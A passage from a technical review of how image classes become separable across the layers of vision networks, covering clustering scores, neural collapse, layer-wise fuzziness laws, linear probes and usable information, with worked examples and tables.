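In AlexNet and VGG-19, the images formed a single peak in most of the convolutional layers. In VGG-19, the broad groups emerged in the last convolutional stage, and the class clusters formed only after the convolutional layers. Even at the output, about 57,000 of the 90,000 images were mostly in large peaks that combined several classes.

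AlexNet has a low ARI even at its output, which is class-specific by design, so by this measure the classes overlap heavily there. Yet the network identifies the correct class for 56.5% of ImageNet's validation images, out of 1000 possible classes. A low ARI in a middle layer is therefore weak evidence about whether that layer distinguishes the classes.

The vision transformer developed its clusters more gradually than the convolutional networks. By block 12, about 40% of an image's neighbours shared its class, although the ARI was still low. The thesis suggests that the networks differed because each transformer block contains several nonlinear steps, and because the data vary in fewer dimensions, which makes gaps in density easier to detect. However, the transformer's activation vectors had only 1,024 numbers each, taken from a single position that gathers information about the whole image,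 while the vectors for the convolutional layers were flattened. We therefore can't attribute the gradual change to the architecture alone.

Image GPT, another transformer in the thesis, was trained without class labels to generate images. Its purity reached 0.35 at layer 20, close to AlexNet's at the output, then dropped to 0 at the end of the network. Images of the same class can therefore become neighbours in the middle of a network trained without labels.

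A measure called capacity, which uses neither neighbours nor clusters, provides independent support for the late separation of classes. Cohen, Chung and colleagues (2020), in *Separability and geometry of object manifolds in deep neural networks*, randomly divided classes into two groups and tested whether a flat boundary could separate them. Separation becomes harder as the number of classes per unit in a layer increases. A layer's capacity is the largest number of classes per unit at which separation usually succeeds. It would be 2 if every class were a single point, and 2/M if each class consisted of M unrelated images.

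In AlexNet, the capacity of the raw pixels was no better than that of unrelated images, but capacity was about ten times higher in the last layers. VGG-16, a slightly shallower relative of VGG-19, showed a similar pattern, with most of the increase in the last layers. Capacity rose mainly because each class came to vary in fewer dimensions. For the most typical images of each class, the effective number of dimensions in AlexNet fell from more than 80 in the early layers to about 20 in the last.

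*Are You Thinking What I'm Thinking?*, a 2026 study by Ponde, Agarwal and Banerjee, examines only the layer just before the final classifier in ResNet-50 and MobileNetV2, a smaller convolutional network. In that layer, the activation patterns for images of cats, dogs and cars were each most similar to the average pattern for their own class, and the patterns for cats and dogs were the most similar to each other. This confirms that classes form clusters near the end of the network, but it doesn't show whether they do so in the middle layers.

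### Untrained networks as a baseline

A convolutional network can rearrange images even with random weights. In the thesis, an untrained ResNet-152 had roughly 50 to 150 density peaks per layer, but more than 85% of the images were in clusters of over 1,000 images. Each class had only 300 images, so these clusters must have combined several classes. After layer 142, the untrained network had far fewer peaks than the trained one, which suggests that the break-up in stage 4 results from training.

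Cohen and colleagues reached a similar conclusion with AlexNet. With random weights, capacity improved very little from layer to layer. When they kept the trained weights but shuffled the images among the classes, capacity stayed constant throughout the network. The increase in capacity across layers thus requires both trained weights and the real classes.

The thesis also tracked the output of a ResNet-152 through 90 passes over the training images. The number of peaks grew from 57 to 394. Purity rose mostly during the first 13 passes, while the ARI rose steadily to 0.45 at the end. Neighbours therefore came to share a class well before the classes formed separate clusters. The same order holds across the layers of the trained network. At layer 148, purity was already 0.5 while the ARI was 0.12.

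### How much depends on the method

A reviewer of Doimo and colleagues questioned whether their algorithm can find density peaks reliably in so many dimensions. It assumes that a peak has less dense surroundings and lies far from any denser point, which is hard to verify. The objection matters for the claims about a single peak at layer 34 and two at layer 97, because these rest on the algorithm. It matters less for the late appearance of the classes, since purity requires no peaks and rises in the same layers. (The reviewer recommended acceptance after seeing additional results.)

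Another reviewer asked whether the result might be peculiar to one training run or to the limited number of classes. The thesis partly answers the first concern, since the ARI at the output of Doimo's own ResNet-152 was only somewhat lower than that of the publicly available one. Doimo and colleagues also used smaller samples, with fewer classes and proportionally fewer images in each, and the purity curve kept its shape. A random sample of 300 classes already includes many similar ones, such as about 35 of ImageNet's 118 dog breeds. With all 1000 classes, purity in the middle layers would probably be lower, because each image would have more images from similar classes near it. With very few classes, purity can start to rise much earlier, as it did at layer 34 for the ten classes of CIFAR-10.

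The choice of k matters little below 300. The use of training images could matter more, because the network has adjusted its weights to them. In the perceptrons of Schilling and colleagues, classes separated better for training images than for new ones in every layer. If the same is true of ResNet-152, purity in the middle layers would be even lower for new images, so the use of training images can't explain the overlap there. It could exaggerate the rise in purity in the last layers, but probably only slightly, because the ResNet-152 in the thesis was about as accurate on test images (78.8%) as on training images.

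The form of the activation vectors has a larger effect. In *Rethinking Nearest Neighbors for Visual Classification*, Jia, Chen and colleagues (2021) gave an ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 photographs of 200 bird species from another data set and predicted the species of each test image from its nearest neighbours among labelled images. With the last stage's output, accuracy was 48% for flattened vectors, 55% for average-pooled vectors and 64% for max-pooled vectors, which keep only the strongest response of each channel. The images and weights were the same in all three cases, so flattening alone made the classes look considerably more mixed.

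They also compared the parts of the network, using max pooling throughout:

| Part of ResNet-50 | Accuracy of the nearest-neighbour prediction |
|---|---|
| First convolution | 6% |
| Stage 1 | 10% |
| Stage 2 | 19% |
| Stage 3 | 35% |
| Stage 4 | 64% |

Guessing would give 0.5%. The last stage brings the largest gain, but accuracy also nearly doubles in each of the two middle stages, and at the end of stage 3 predictions from the neighbours are correct for more than a third of the birds. Accuracy rises more gradually here than purity does in ResNet-152. The two measures are not directly comparable, because a prediction can be correct even if most of the neighbours belong to other species, as long as no single one of those species outweighs the right one. Some of the difference may come from the score and some from the pooling.

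Euclidean distance and cosine similarity, which compares only the directions of two vectors, gave almost the same result (63.7% and 63.3%). But Jia and colleagues had first scaled the vectors to the same length, which makes the two measures rank neighbours identically. Their result therefore does not show whether Euclidean distance between unscaled vectors, as in the ResNet-152 measurements, makes middle layers look more mixed. It might, because images with weak activations overall lie closer to the origin and so tend to be closer to all other images, whatever their class. The simple "hub" images that appear in thousands of neighbourhoods in the middle of ResNet-152 may be an example.

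## Small data sets and long training: class clusters form earlier

In networks trained on ImageNet, clusters for single classes formed only in the last layers. Studies of smaller data sets, such as MNIST and CIFAR-10, often find that classes start to separate in the first layers. Many of these studies also continue training long after the network classifies every training image correctly, which packs each class more tightly. They also use different scores from the ImageNet work, so the two sets of results may not contradict each other.

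### Neural collapse inside a network

In 2020, Papyan, Han and Donoho described neural collapse, their name for what happens in the last hidden layer when training continues after the training error has reached zero. The activation vectors of each class move closer to the class mean, and the class means spread out evenly around the overall mean. They become equally far from the overall mean, and the angle between any two, measured from that point, has a cosine of −1/(C − 1) for C classes. With ten classes, the angle is about 96 degrees. The weights of the final layer align with the class means, and the network comes to pick the class with the nearest mean.

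Two groups looked for the same changes in earlier layers. Parker, Onal and colleagues (2023), in *Neural Collapse in the Intermediate Hidden Layers of Classification Neural Networks*, measured the shrinkage of classes with a score that equals separation fuzziness divided by the number of classes. Rangamani, Lindegaard and colleagues (2023), in *Feature learning in deep classifiers through Intermediate Neural Collapse*, used the share of the total variance that lies within classes:

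share = Tr(SSw) / (Tr(SSw) + Tr(SSb))

They call a layer collapsed if this share is below about 0.2. Unlike fuzziness, this share includes variation in all directions, so a layer can have low fuzziness and still not count as collapsed if images of the same class vary widely in directions unrelated to class.

Parker and colleagues trained VGG11, ResNet18 and a fully connected network with six hidden layers on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers. They used no data augmentation and replaced cross-entropy with a squared-error loss because it produces a stronger collapse. After training, they passed the training images through each network and flattened the activations.

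In most networks, nearly all the drop in within-class variability happened in the shallower layers. The angles between class means kept widening through the whole network. On MNIST and SVHN, assigning each image to the nearest class mean in a fairly shallow layer already gave the same answers as the complete network, but on CIFAR-100 this happened only in the final layers.

CIFAR-100 was also the only data set where training did not noticeably reduce within-class variability, and its values were noisy. This may be because it has a hundred classes, or because it has only 500 training images per class, a tenth as many as CIFAR-10. Parker and colleagues did not vary the number of classes on its own, so their results can't separate the two explanations.

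Rangamani and colleagues trained convolutional networks, ResNets and fully connected networks on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN. In each network, all layers past a certain depth were collapsed. In these layers, assigning each image to the nearest class mean was about as accurate as using the network itself. The class means were less evenly spaced in the earlier collapsed layers than near the output, especially in the convolutional networks.

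They also tested whether collapsed layers need to learn anything. In ten-layer fully connected networks for MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, they fixed the upper layers to weight matrices with the evenly spaced structure and trained only the layers below. Accuracy did not suffer when they fixed layers 7 to 10, but it dropped when they also fixed lower layers. On easy data, then, a network can do the essential work of separating the classes well before its output. (The tunnel effect, in which the later layers of a network add little to its accuracy, is a related finding.)

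### A constant factor per layer

He and Su found a more regular pattern in the same kind of long training. If D_0 is the fuzziness of the input and D_l the fuzziness after layer l, then

D_l ≈ ρ^l · D_0

where ρ is a constant between 0 and 1. In a 20-layer fully connected network trained on Fashion-MNIST, ρ was 0.818, so fuzziness halved about every 3.5 layers. By the last hidden layer it would be down to about 2% of its initial value.

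Each layer contributes equally to the decrease on a logarithmic scale, so the absolute decrease is largest in the early layers. With a ρ of 0.818, half of the total decrease takes place in the first three or four layers.

The pattern also appeared in AlexNet and VGG13 trained on CIFAR-10, after He and Su adjusted the filter sizes and channel numbers. Standard VGG networks followed it only approximately. In small ResNets, it held from block to block rather than from layer to layer, and in ResNet18 it was less clear. He and Su suggest that convolutional networks may need a different score that accounts for the structure of their features.

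Several experimental choices made the pattern look more regular than it would in ordinary use. By default, the experiments used only 1,000 training images, shrunk to 10 × 10 pixels for the fully connected networks. For each optimization method, the researchers tried five or seven learning rates and kept the network that fitted the law best. Without batch normalization, which rescales the activations using their mean and spread over a batch of images, the pattern was usually unclear.

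Most importantly, the law describes training images. It held less closely on test images, and a network can follow it closely yet classify new images poorly. One 20-layer network classified all 1,000 of its CIFAR-10 training images correctly but only 24% of the test images, even though its fuzziness followed the law almost perfectly (a correlation of −0.997 between layer number and the logarithm of D).

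### When layers share the work equally

Many networks don't follow the constant-factor law. Shi, Pan and Dokmanić (2024), in *Spring-block theory of feature learning in deep neural networks*, trained the same fully connected network on MNIST with different settings and obtained very different curves. They used a slightly different score, the logarithm of Tr(SSw)/Tr(SSb). With a strongly nonlinear activation function and little randomness in training, most of the class separation happened in the last layers. More randomness spread the separation more evenly across the layers, and still more shifted it to the first layers. Wrong labels, a high learning rate, small batches and dropout, which switches off random units during training, all had similar effects.

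To explain this, they compare a network to a row of blocks connected by springs. One end of the row is fixed, and a force pulls the other end towards a target. Each spring stands for a layer, and its extension for how much that layer separates the classes. Without friction, all springs extend equally. Friction, which represents nonlinearity, absorbs some of the pull at each block, so less of it reaches the springs near the fixed end. At rest, each spring is longer than the one before it by

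μ_forward / k

where μ_forward is the friction against movement towards the target and k is the stiffness of the springs. The last layers therefore do the most.

Random shaking, which represents noise in training, frees blocks that are stuck. Under strong shaking, the difference between neighbouring springs becomes

(μ_forward − μ_backward) / 2k

If the friction against backward movement is larger, this difference is negative and the first springs extend the most. At an intermediate level of shaking, all springs extend equally, which corresponds to the constant-factor law. The University of Basel describes a demonstration with a folding ruler pinned at one end. Slowly pulling the other end opens the outer segments while the inner ones barely move, but shaking the ruler during the pull opens all the segments more evenly.

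The model reproduces the shape of the curves, but it does not derive the friction from the network's weights. Shi and colleagues also note that the model applies to networks whose inner layers are alike, which excludes a standard ResNet, where the grid size and number of channels change between stages. However, they found the same behaviour in a seven-layer convolutional network on CIFAR-10. In another convolutional network, most of the class separation initially happened in the last layers. Adding noise spread it more evenly across the layers and improved accuracy.

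The same architecture, trained on the same images, can have well-separated or mixed classes in its middle layers depending on the learning rate or the batch size. This is awkward for the common view that overlap is a sign of general features. If that view were right, these settings would have to change how general the features are, which nobody has shown here.

Batch normalisation also affects class clusters, but less uniformly. *Impact of Batch Normalization on Convolutional Network Representations* compares VGG-16 networks trained on CIFAR-10 with and without it, using four random seeds each. The paper measures cluster purity with the Davies–Bouldin index. For each pair of classes, the index divides the sum of their average spreads by the distance between their centres. It then averages each class's highest value, so a low index means pure clusters. From layer 6 of the 13 convolutional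 layers onward, the networks with batch normalisation had purer class clusters, except in layers 11 and 12. Their initial learning rate was also ten times higher, so batch normalisation may not account for the whole difference.

The same networks provide evidence that clusters can form late even on CIFAR-10. The study also grouped the pooled activation vectors without labels. The number of clusters that gave the best index settled at ten, the number of classes, only in the final layers.

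### Overlap on held-out images

Most of these results come from training images. *Certified Topological Interaction in Neural Representations* (Majhi, 2026) measured overlap mainly on images the network had not seen in training, and its score includes a shuffled-label baseline.

The score compares two classes at a time. For each, Majhi took the activation vectors of 200 images and reduced them to five dimensions with PCA. Now imagine a ball of radius r around every point. The balls of each class together fill a region, and the two regions may overlap. The Euler characteristic of the overlap is the number of its separate pieces, minus the number of holes through them, plus the number of enclosed cavities, with further alternating terms in higher dimensions. Thoroughly mixed classes produce many small areas of overlap even when the balls are small. Majhi adds up the absolute value of this count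 over all radii, from 0 to half the median distance between points. The interaction quotient is then

quotient = total for the real labels / average total for shuffled labels

A quotient of 1 means the classes are as mixed as two random groups of images, and a quotient near 0 means they hardly overlap.

The shuffled labels also provide a significance test. If none of 199 shuffles gives a total as low as the real labels do, the p-value is 1/200, or 0.005. The count misses ring-shaped overlaps, because a ring has one piece and one hole and so counts as 0, the same as if the classes did not touch. Majhi therefore checked whether the count stayed at 0 just after the closest balls of the two classes had met, and it never did in 52,650 measurements.

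In a ResNet-56 trained on CIFAR-10, the average quotient for the 45 pairs of classes fell as follows:

| Part of ResNet-56 | Average quotient | Change from the part before |
|---|---|---|
| First convolution (stem) | 0.72 | – |
| Stage 1 | 0.63 | −0.09 |
| Stage 2 | 0.57 | −0.06 |
| Stage 3 (last) | 0.18 | −0.39 |

Almost three quarters of the decrease took place in the last stage. This ResNet has nine blocks in each stage, so a much shorter stage can't explain the late drop, though it might in ResNet-152. The raw pixels already had a quotient of about 0.74, so the stem contributed almost nothing.

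Cats and dogs separated later than most pairs. Up to stage 1, the test could not distinguish them from two random groups. They first passed it at stage 2, the middle stage, and still had a quotient of 0.53 at the end of the network. But the test is easy to pass. Even in untrained networks, 34 to 40 of the 45 pairs passed it, and a pair can pass with a quotient as high as 0.9.

Separation can also arise without shared features. Majhi trained a ResNet-20 on random labels, which it memorised almost perfectly. The quotients for these labels on the training images were 1.02, 1.01 and 0.99 up to the second stage, and 0.26 in the last. Memorising therefore separated the groups only in the last stage. The modest separation of real classes in earlier stages must have another source, and part of it is already present in the pixels.

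#### A score that measured size instead of overlap

Majhi also followed five ResNet-20 networks through 80 epochs (passes over the training images) and tested whether each pair of classes had separated further from one checkpoint to the next. The first version of this analysis used the total for the real labels without normalizing it. That total is measured in units of length, so it grows when all activation vectors move apart, even if the classes stay equally mixed.

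In the first epoch, the average total for shuffled labels grew twentyfold in the last stage because the activations had spread out. All 1,125 significant changes found in that epoch appeared to be increases in overlap, even though the average quotient was falling. After Majhi divided each total by the largest radius to remove the unit, the number of significant changes over all of training dropped from 5,633 to 2,707, of which 2,026 were decreases. The same error could affect any comparison of raw distances between layers or training times.

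In the corrected analysis, most of the significant changes occurred within the first eight epochs. By the end of training, the average quotient had fallen from 0.78 to 0.16 in the last stage, but only from 0.76 to 0.73 in the stem.

#### Augmentation and weight decay

To find out which training choices matter, Majhi compared 96 ResNets that differed in depth, width, weight decay and augmentation. Augmentation (random cropping and mirroring of the training images) lowered the quotient in the last stage for 44 of the 45 pairs, from 0.23 to 0.17 on average. It lowered the quotient for 24 pairs in stage 2 and 11 in stage 1.

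Weight decay, which penalises large weights, often reduced overlap in the last stage, but it also reduced the shuffled-label baseline, and the quotient rose slightly for 32 pairs. It compressed the whole arrangement without separating the classes any better. Accuracy still rose by 3.3 percentage points, compared with 5.5 for augmentation, so better classification doesn't always mean less overlap.

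The quotient can show overlap between classes that don't overlap, because the vectors are first reduced to five dimensions. Simply counting neighbours from the other class worked about as well for ranking pairs of classes by how easily a classifier confuses them, and it showed the same timing during training. The quotient method is much less effective in the deeper layers of ImageNet networks because the distances between images become too similar, so Majhi's conclusions about image classifiers cover only small networks.

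### Variability that rises during collapse

Whether a class becomes less variable during neural collapse depends on which kind of variation is measured. In *Topological Neural Collapse*, Enbar-Salo and Farias Sales Rocha Neto (2026) trained fully connected networks with six hidden layers and computed the correlation between every pair of units across the images of each class. They then split each class at random into two halves, repeated the calculation for each half and compared the strongest correlations that together connect all the units.

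During training on CIFAR-10, the usual measure of within-class variability in the last hidden layer fell from 21.3 to 0.034, while the difference between the two halves of a class grew 61-fold. That difference grew 81-fold on MNIST, 242-fold on Fashion-MNIST and 14-fold on CIFAR-100, though the two measures were only weakly related during training on CIFAR-100.

Units that never respond to a class explain some of this, because their correlations are undefined and the study set them to zero. By the end of training, they made up 24 to 56% of the layer for an average class. When most of these units were removed, the difference still grew at least 47-fold on the three simpler data sets. On CIFAR-100, only 161 of 4,096 units remained, too few for a reliable result.

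The two measures are compatible. A correlation shows whether two units vary together, regardless of how much they vary. As a class shrinks towards its mean, the correlations depend on ever smaller differences between images, which may well be less stable. The result is about the last layers of fully connected networks, so it is still unclear whether it applies to the middle layers of a convolutional network.

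### Why ImageNet looks different

The studies differ in several respects at once:

| Study | Network and data | Images measured | Where classes separate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doimo and colleagues | ResNet-152, ImageNet | Training | In the last stage |
| Parker and colleagues | VGG11 and ResNet18, five small data sets | Training | Mostly in the shallower layers, except on CIFAR-100 |
| Rangamani and colleagues | Convolutional networks and ResNets, four small data sets | Mostly training | From some hidden layer onward |
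| He and Su | AlexNet and VGG13, CIFAR-10 | Training | By a similar factor in every layer |
| *Impact of Batch Normalization on Convolutional Network Representations* | VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | Training | One cluster per class only in the final layers |
| Majhi | ResNet-56, CIFAR-10 | Held-out | Mostly in the last stage |

The number of classes probably matters, at least for neighbourhood purity, but none of these studies varied it while keeping everything else the same. The CIFAR-100 exception is weak evidence that it matters, because a hundred classes evidently don't prevent collapse near the output. When Enbar-Salo and Farias Sales Rocha Neto trained a similar fully connected network on all 100 classes, the usual measure fell from 48 to 0.0013 in its last hidden layer.

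*Deep Learning Through the Lens of Example Difficulty* (Baldock, Maennel and Neyshabur, 2021) gives more evidence that easy images need fewer layers. Its method predicts the class of each image from the image's nearest neighbours in every layer. An image's prediction depth is the first layer from which this prediction always agrees with the network's final answer. The network tended to learn images with a small prediction depth earlier in training and to classify them more accurately. The classes in a data set with many easy images should therefore appear to separate in earlier layers on average, even if the hard images separate only in late ones.

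Extra depth, however, does not seem to make classes separate earlier. When Majhi compared ResNets of 20 and 56 layers on CIFAR-10, the deeper ones had slightly more overlap in stage 2, for 25 of the 45 class pairs. Separation depended on a layer's stage rather than on how many layers came before it. This comparison covers only residual networks on one data set. ImageNet classes may separate late because they are harder, but that remains a conjecture.

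Classes look better separated when measured on training images, as He and Su confirmed for fully connected networks. This alone can't explain the contrast with ImageNet, because Doimo and colleagues also used training images. But the small networks had usually learned their training images perfectly, whereas the ResNet-152 in Doimo's thesis still misclassified about a fifth of its training images after 90 epochs. Longer training might therefore tighten ImageNet's classes in earlier layers as well, though none of these studies tested this. The effect of longer training may depend on the score used. The constant-factor law took about 100 epochs to emerge in a fully connected network on Fashion-MNIST, while in Majhi's ResNet-20 networks on CIFAR-10, most of the significant changes in overlap on held-out images came in the first eight epochs.

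The choice of score could account for much of the contrast, as a simple calculation shows. Suppose two classes vary equally in 50 directions, with a variance of 1 in each, and their means differ in only one of them. If the means move apart so that fuzziness falls by the same factor at each step, the average squared distances change like this:

| Fuzziness | Squared distance within a class | Squared distance between classes | Difference |
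|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 100 | 101 | 1% |
| 1 | 100 | 104 | 4% |
| 0.25 | 100 | 116 | 16% |
| 0.06 | 100 | 164 | 64% |

Fuzziness improves steadily from the first step, but the distances hardly change until the last two. A score based on neighbours could therefore show a late, sudden separation in a network that follows the constant-factor law. Real layers are more complicated, since the number of directions in which images vary also changes with depth. A direct test would compute fuzziness and purity on the same layers of an ImageNet network, which none of these studies did.

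## Reading class labels from a layer with a linear classifier

A linear probe learns from labelled images which combinations of activations differ between classes, so unlike a distance-based score, it can ignore directions unrelated to class. Probes can therefore identify classes in layers where the class clusters still overlap heavily. In networks trained on ImageNet, they do so throughout the middle layers.

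### Probe accuracy by depth

For an activation vector h from a frozen layer, a linear probe computes

p = softmax(W h + b)

W contains one row of weights for each class, and b contains one constant for each class. The network's final layer uses the same formula, and training the probe minimises the same cross-entropy loss as training the network. This loss is convex in W and b, so the probe's training can't get stuck in a poor local minimum. Linear decodability is the probe's accuracy on images it wasn't trained on.

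Alain and Bengio probed an ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 after each of its sixteen blocks, with one pooled number per channel. These are some of the errors on validation images:

| Position of the probe | Channels | Probe error |
|---|---|---|
| Input image | 3 | 0.99 |
| Block 1 | 256 | 0.94 |
| Block 3 (end of stage 1) | 256 | 0.88 |
| Block 7 (end of stage 2) | 512 | 0.76 |
| Block 8 | 1,024 | 0.77 |
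| Block 13 (end of stage 3) | 1,024 | 0.51 |
| Block 14 | 2,048 | 0.41 |
| Block 16 (end of stage 4) | 2,048 | 0.31 |

The error fell at every block except block 8, where it rose by 0.01. It fell from 0.88 to 0.51 across stages 2 and 3, more than half of the total decrease. A linear classifier at the end of the middle layers thus picks the correct class out of 1000 for 49% of new images, compared with 0.1% for guessing.

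Deeper layers have more channels, which gives the probe more inputs, but this can't be the main reason for the decrease in error. The error also fell within each stage, where the number of channels is constant, and hardly changed when that number doubled at blocks 4 and 8. The error for the input image is less informative. If Alain and Bengio pooled the image in the same way as the other layers, that probe received only the image's average red, green and blue values.

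Probe accuracy often improves steadily with depth, but not always. Alain and Bengio also built a network of 128 fully connected layers for MNIST, with a shortcut around the first half. The network learned, but their probes detected no useful signal in the bypassed half.

### Readable classes without clusters

*An unsupervised tour through the hidden pathways of deep neural networks* allows a direct comparison of probes and clusters. Doimo trained and tested probes on ResNet-152 with the same 90,000 images from 300 classes that he had used to search for density peaks (75,000 for training and 15,000 for testing). Probe accuracy rose almost linearly with depth and reached its maximum after layer 151. The ARI was still about 0 at layer 142, so probe accuracy had been rising for more than a hundred layers before any clusters resembled the classes.

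Probe accuracy in separating animals from artefacts levelled off near layer 124, well inside stage 3. Unlike the clustering algorithm, a probe uses the labels and doesn't need a dip in density between the groups.

The comparison isn't entirely even, because the probes used pooled vectors and the clusters used flattened ones. The network had also trained on all 90,000 images, so the 15,000 test images were new only to the probes. But neither difference is likely to explain a gap of a hundred layers.

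In the vision transformer, where both methods used the same 1,024 numbers per image, the rises in clustering and probe accuracy were closer together. For the 300 classes, the ARI began to rise at block 13 and probe accuracy levelled off around block 18. For animals and artefacts, the corresponding blocks were 7 and 11. Clusters therefore started to form while probe accuracy was still rising.

On small data sets, probes often reach nearly their full accuracy early in the network. Masarczyk, Ostaszewski and colleagues (2023), in *The Tunnel Effect*, trained a VGG-19 on CIFAR-10 and found that a probe on layer 7 achieved at least 98% of the network's final accuracy. The remaining layers, which they call the tunnel, mainly moved images of the same class closer to their centre and pushed the centres of different classes apart. Much of the tightening therefore happened after a linear classifier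 could read the classes.

Masarczyk and colleagues also varied the number of classes, which the studies of neural collapse had not varied alone. In a VGG-19 trained on 30 or 50 of CIFAR-100's classes, a linear classifier reached 95% of the network's final accuracy at layer 8. With all 100 classes, it did so at layer 9. The effect was larger in a ResNet-34 trained on CINIC-10, a bigger data set with classes similar to those of CIFAR-10, where the threshold moved from layer 9 with three or five classes to layer 17 with all ten. Labels therefore seem to become linearly readable at a later layer when there are more classes, and how much later depends on the network. However, the networks trained on fewer classes also had fewer training images, although the number of training steps was the same.

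### Two calculations

Either a probe or a distance-based score can indicate complete class separation when the other indicates none. The two examples below show that this is possible, using artificial points rather than activations from a network.

In the first example, each point has 1,001 coordinates. The first coordinate has a mean of +1 in class A and −1 in class B, with a standard deviation of 0.25 in both. The other 1,000 coordinates are standard normal noise, the same for both classes. A linear rule that uses only the sign of the first coordinate misclassifies about 0.003% of points, those whose first coordinate is more than four standard deviations from its class mean in the direction of the other class.

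The distances hardly reveal the classes at all. For two independent values with variance v, the expected squared difference is 2v, so the noise contributes 2,000 to every squared distance. The first coordinate adds 0.125 within a class and 4.125 between classes:

within: 2,000 + 0.125 ≈ 2,000

between: 2,000 + 0.125 + 4 ≈ 2,004

Squared distances vary from pair to pair with a standard deviation of about 90, so a difference of 4 is very small by comparison. With 1,000 points per class, about 53% of a point's 30 nearest neighbours would share its class, compared with 50% by chance. The GDV is about −0.0007. But separation fuzziness is 0.0625/1, or 0.06, because it uses only the direction in which the class means differ.

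These are population values, and a score computed on a sample may differ. With 1,000 points per class, small chance differences in the noise coordinates would tilt the line between the class means, and fuzziness would be about 0.25.

The second example has two coordinates and four tight blobs. Class A has blobs at (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and class B at (1, −1) and (−1, 1), all with a standard deviation of 0.1. This is the XOR (exclusive or) pattern, in which the class depends on whether the two coordinates have the same sign. Every point's nearest neighbours belong to its own class, as long as each blob contains enough points. But no straight line separates the classes. The best line cuts off one blob and misclassifies the other blob of that class, which is a quarter of the points. A probe trained with cross-entropy does worse, because its loss is lowest when it gives both classes a probability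 of one half everywhere.

| Score | One useful coordinate among 1,001 | Four blobs in an XOR pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Errors of the best linear rule | 0.003% | 25% |
| Neighbourhood purity | about 0.53 | 1 |
| GDV | about 0 | about −0.18 |
| Separation fuzziness | 0.06 | no finite value, since the class means coincide |

If a clustering algorithm found the four blobs, the ARI would be 0.5, because each class would be split into two pure clusters.

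The next layer of a network could make the XOR classes linearly separable with two units, one computing x₁ + x₂ and the other −x₁ − x₂, each followed by the rectified linear function. The sum of their outputs is |x₁ + x₂|, which is about 2 for class A and about 0 for class B. The layer would put the existing information about the classes into a form that a linear classifier can use. It would add no new information, since it computes its output entirely from the two coordinates.

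### Class information and ease of access

The same is true of every layer in a classifier. Mutual information, written I(H; Y), measures how much knowing an activation vector H reduces the uncertainty about the class Y, if there is no limit on the computation that turns one into the other. The data processing inequality states that processing can't increase it. For an image X and two successive layers H₁ and H₂,

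I(H₂; Y) ≤ I(H₁; Y) ≤ I(X; Y)

In a ResNet, this applies to the outputs of successive blocks, since the shortcuts carry information around the layers inside them.

No layer can contain more information about the class than the pixels do, and the middle layers contain at least as much as the output. In this strict sense, class information is already present before the late layers. Alain and Bengio illustrate this by comparing a photograph of a lion with a printout of the image file as hexadecimal code. The code contains at least as much information, but a person could quickly recognize the lion only from the photograph.

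What grows with depth is how easily a simple classifier can get at the information. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, give this idea a precise definition. They first choose a family V of allowed prediction rules, such as all linear classifiers. The V-entropy of Y given H is the lowest average loss that any rule in the family can achieve:

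H_V(Y | H) = min over f in V of the average of −log f(y | h)

(Strictly, it is the infimum, because the best rule may exist only as a limit.) The usable information is the improvement over the best prediction without H:

I_V(H → Y) = H_V(Y | nothing) − H_V(Y | H)

If V contains every possible rule, this equals the mutual information. If V contains only linear classifiers with a softmax output, we can estimate it from the loss of a well-trained probe. With 1000 equally common classes, the best prediction without the image gives each class a probability of 1/1000, for a loss of ln 1000 ≈ 6.9. If a probe's held-out loss is 2.5, the estimate is about 4.4 nats of linearly usable information.

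In the XOR example, mutual information is 1 bit both before and after the extra layer, while linearly usable information rises from 0 to nearly 1 bit. Xu and colleagues give encryption as another example. An encrypted message contains the same information as the plain text, but a reader with limited computing power can predict almost nothing from it until someone decrypts it. These gains in usable information don't contradict the data processing inequality. *Data Checklist* (2024) notes that processing creates no new information but can make existing information more usable.

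Low probe accuracy can therefore mean either that the layer has lost the class information or that it holds the information in a form the probe can't extract. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) describes the second case, in which total information is high but usable information is low. For classes that the network's output identifies correctly, the inequality rules out the first explanation in the early layers.

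Later layers do seem to discard other details of the image. Spiridonov, Rahmansetayesh and Baldi (2026), in *Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks*, studied nine convolutional networks trained on ImageNet. For each convolutional layer, they took the patch of activations that the filters read at one position and trained a linear decoder to reconstruct it from the layer's output there. In seven of the networks, including VGG16 and ResNet-50, the reconstruction captured almost all the variance of the patch in the first layer but only 10 to 40% in the last. (These figures exclude layers with 1 × 1 filters.)

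These percentages are lower bounds, since larger decoders recovered more. They also compare each layer with its own input, not with the original image. Still, they are consistent with a network that makes the class easier to read while losing details that a linear decoder could recover from earlier layers.

### How the choice of probe changes the result

A probe on a flattened layer can have hundreds of millions of weights. It can then fit its training images even if their labels are random, so researchers usually reduce the number of inputs first. For Inception v3, another convolutional network, Alain and Bengio gave each probe 1,000 randomly chosen activations instead of pooled channels. Some layers had about 4,000 activations, so their probes received about a quarter of them, but one layer had 426,320, so its probe received only 0.2%. They found no fair solution to this imbalance, although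 the error still fell almost steadily with depth.

A probe's accuracy also depends on the number of training images. In the example with 1,001 coordinates, a simple probe that assigns each point to the nearest class mean misclassifies about 0.1% of points if it has learned the means from 10,000 points per class. The error rate rises to about 9% with 1,000 points per class and about 44% with ten. The useful coordinate is the same in all three cases, but with fewer points, the learned means differ more by chance in the other coordinates, and those differences cause errors.

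This may be relevant to a disagreement about broad groups of classes. The thesis found that a probe could tell animals from artefacts as well at layer 124 of ResNet-152 as at the output, and the 2017 study of class hierarchies had found that early layers nearly match the output for the broadest groups. Malashin, Yachnaya and Mullin (2025), in *Hypernym Bias*, found no such thing. They divided ImageNet's classes into 398 animals, 522 artefacts and 80 others, and probed ResNet-18, ResNet-50 and a vision transformer. In every experiment, the middle layers were less accurate than the top. These are their results for ResNet-18:

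| Part of ResNet-18 | Probe trained on the three groups | Probe trained on all 1000 classes |
|---|---|---|
| Stage 1 | 70.4% | 73.2% |
| Stage 2 | 77.9% | 79.6% |
| Stage 3 | 87.3% | 87.7% |
| Stage 4 | 93.4% | 95.5% |

Both columns show how often the probe chose the correct group. Always choosing "artefact" would give 52%.

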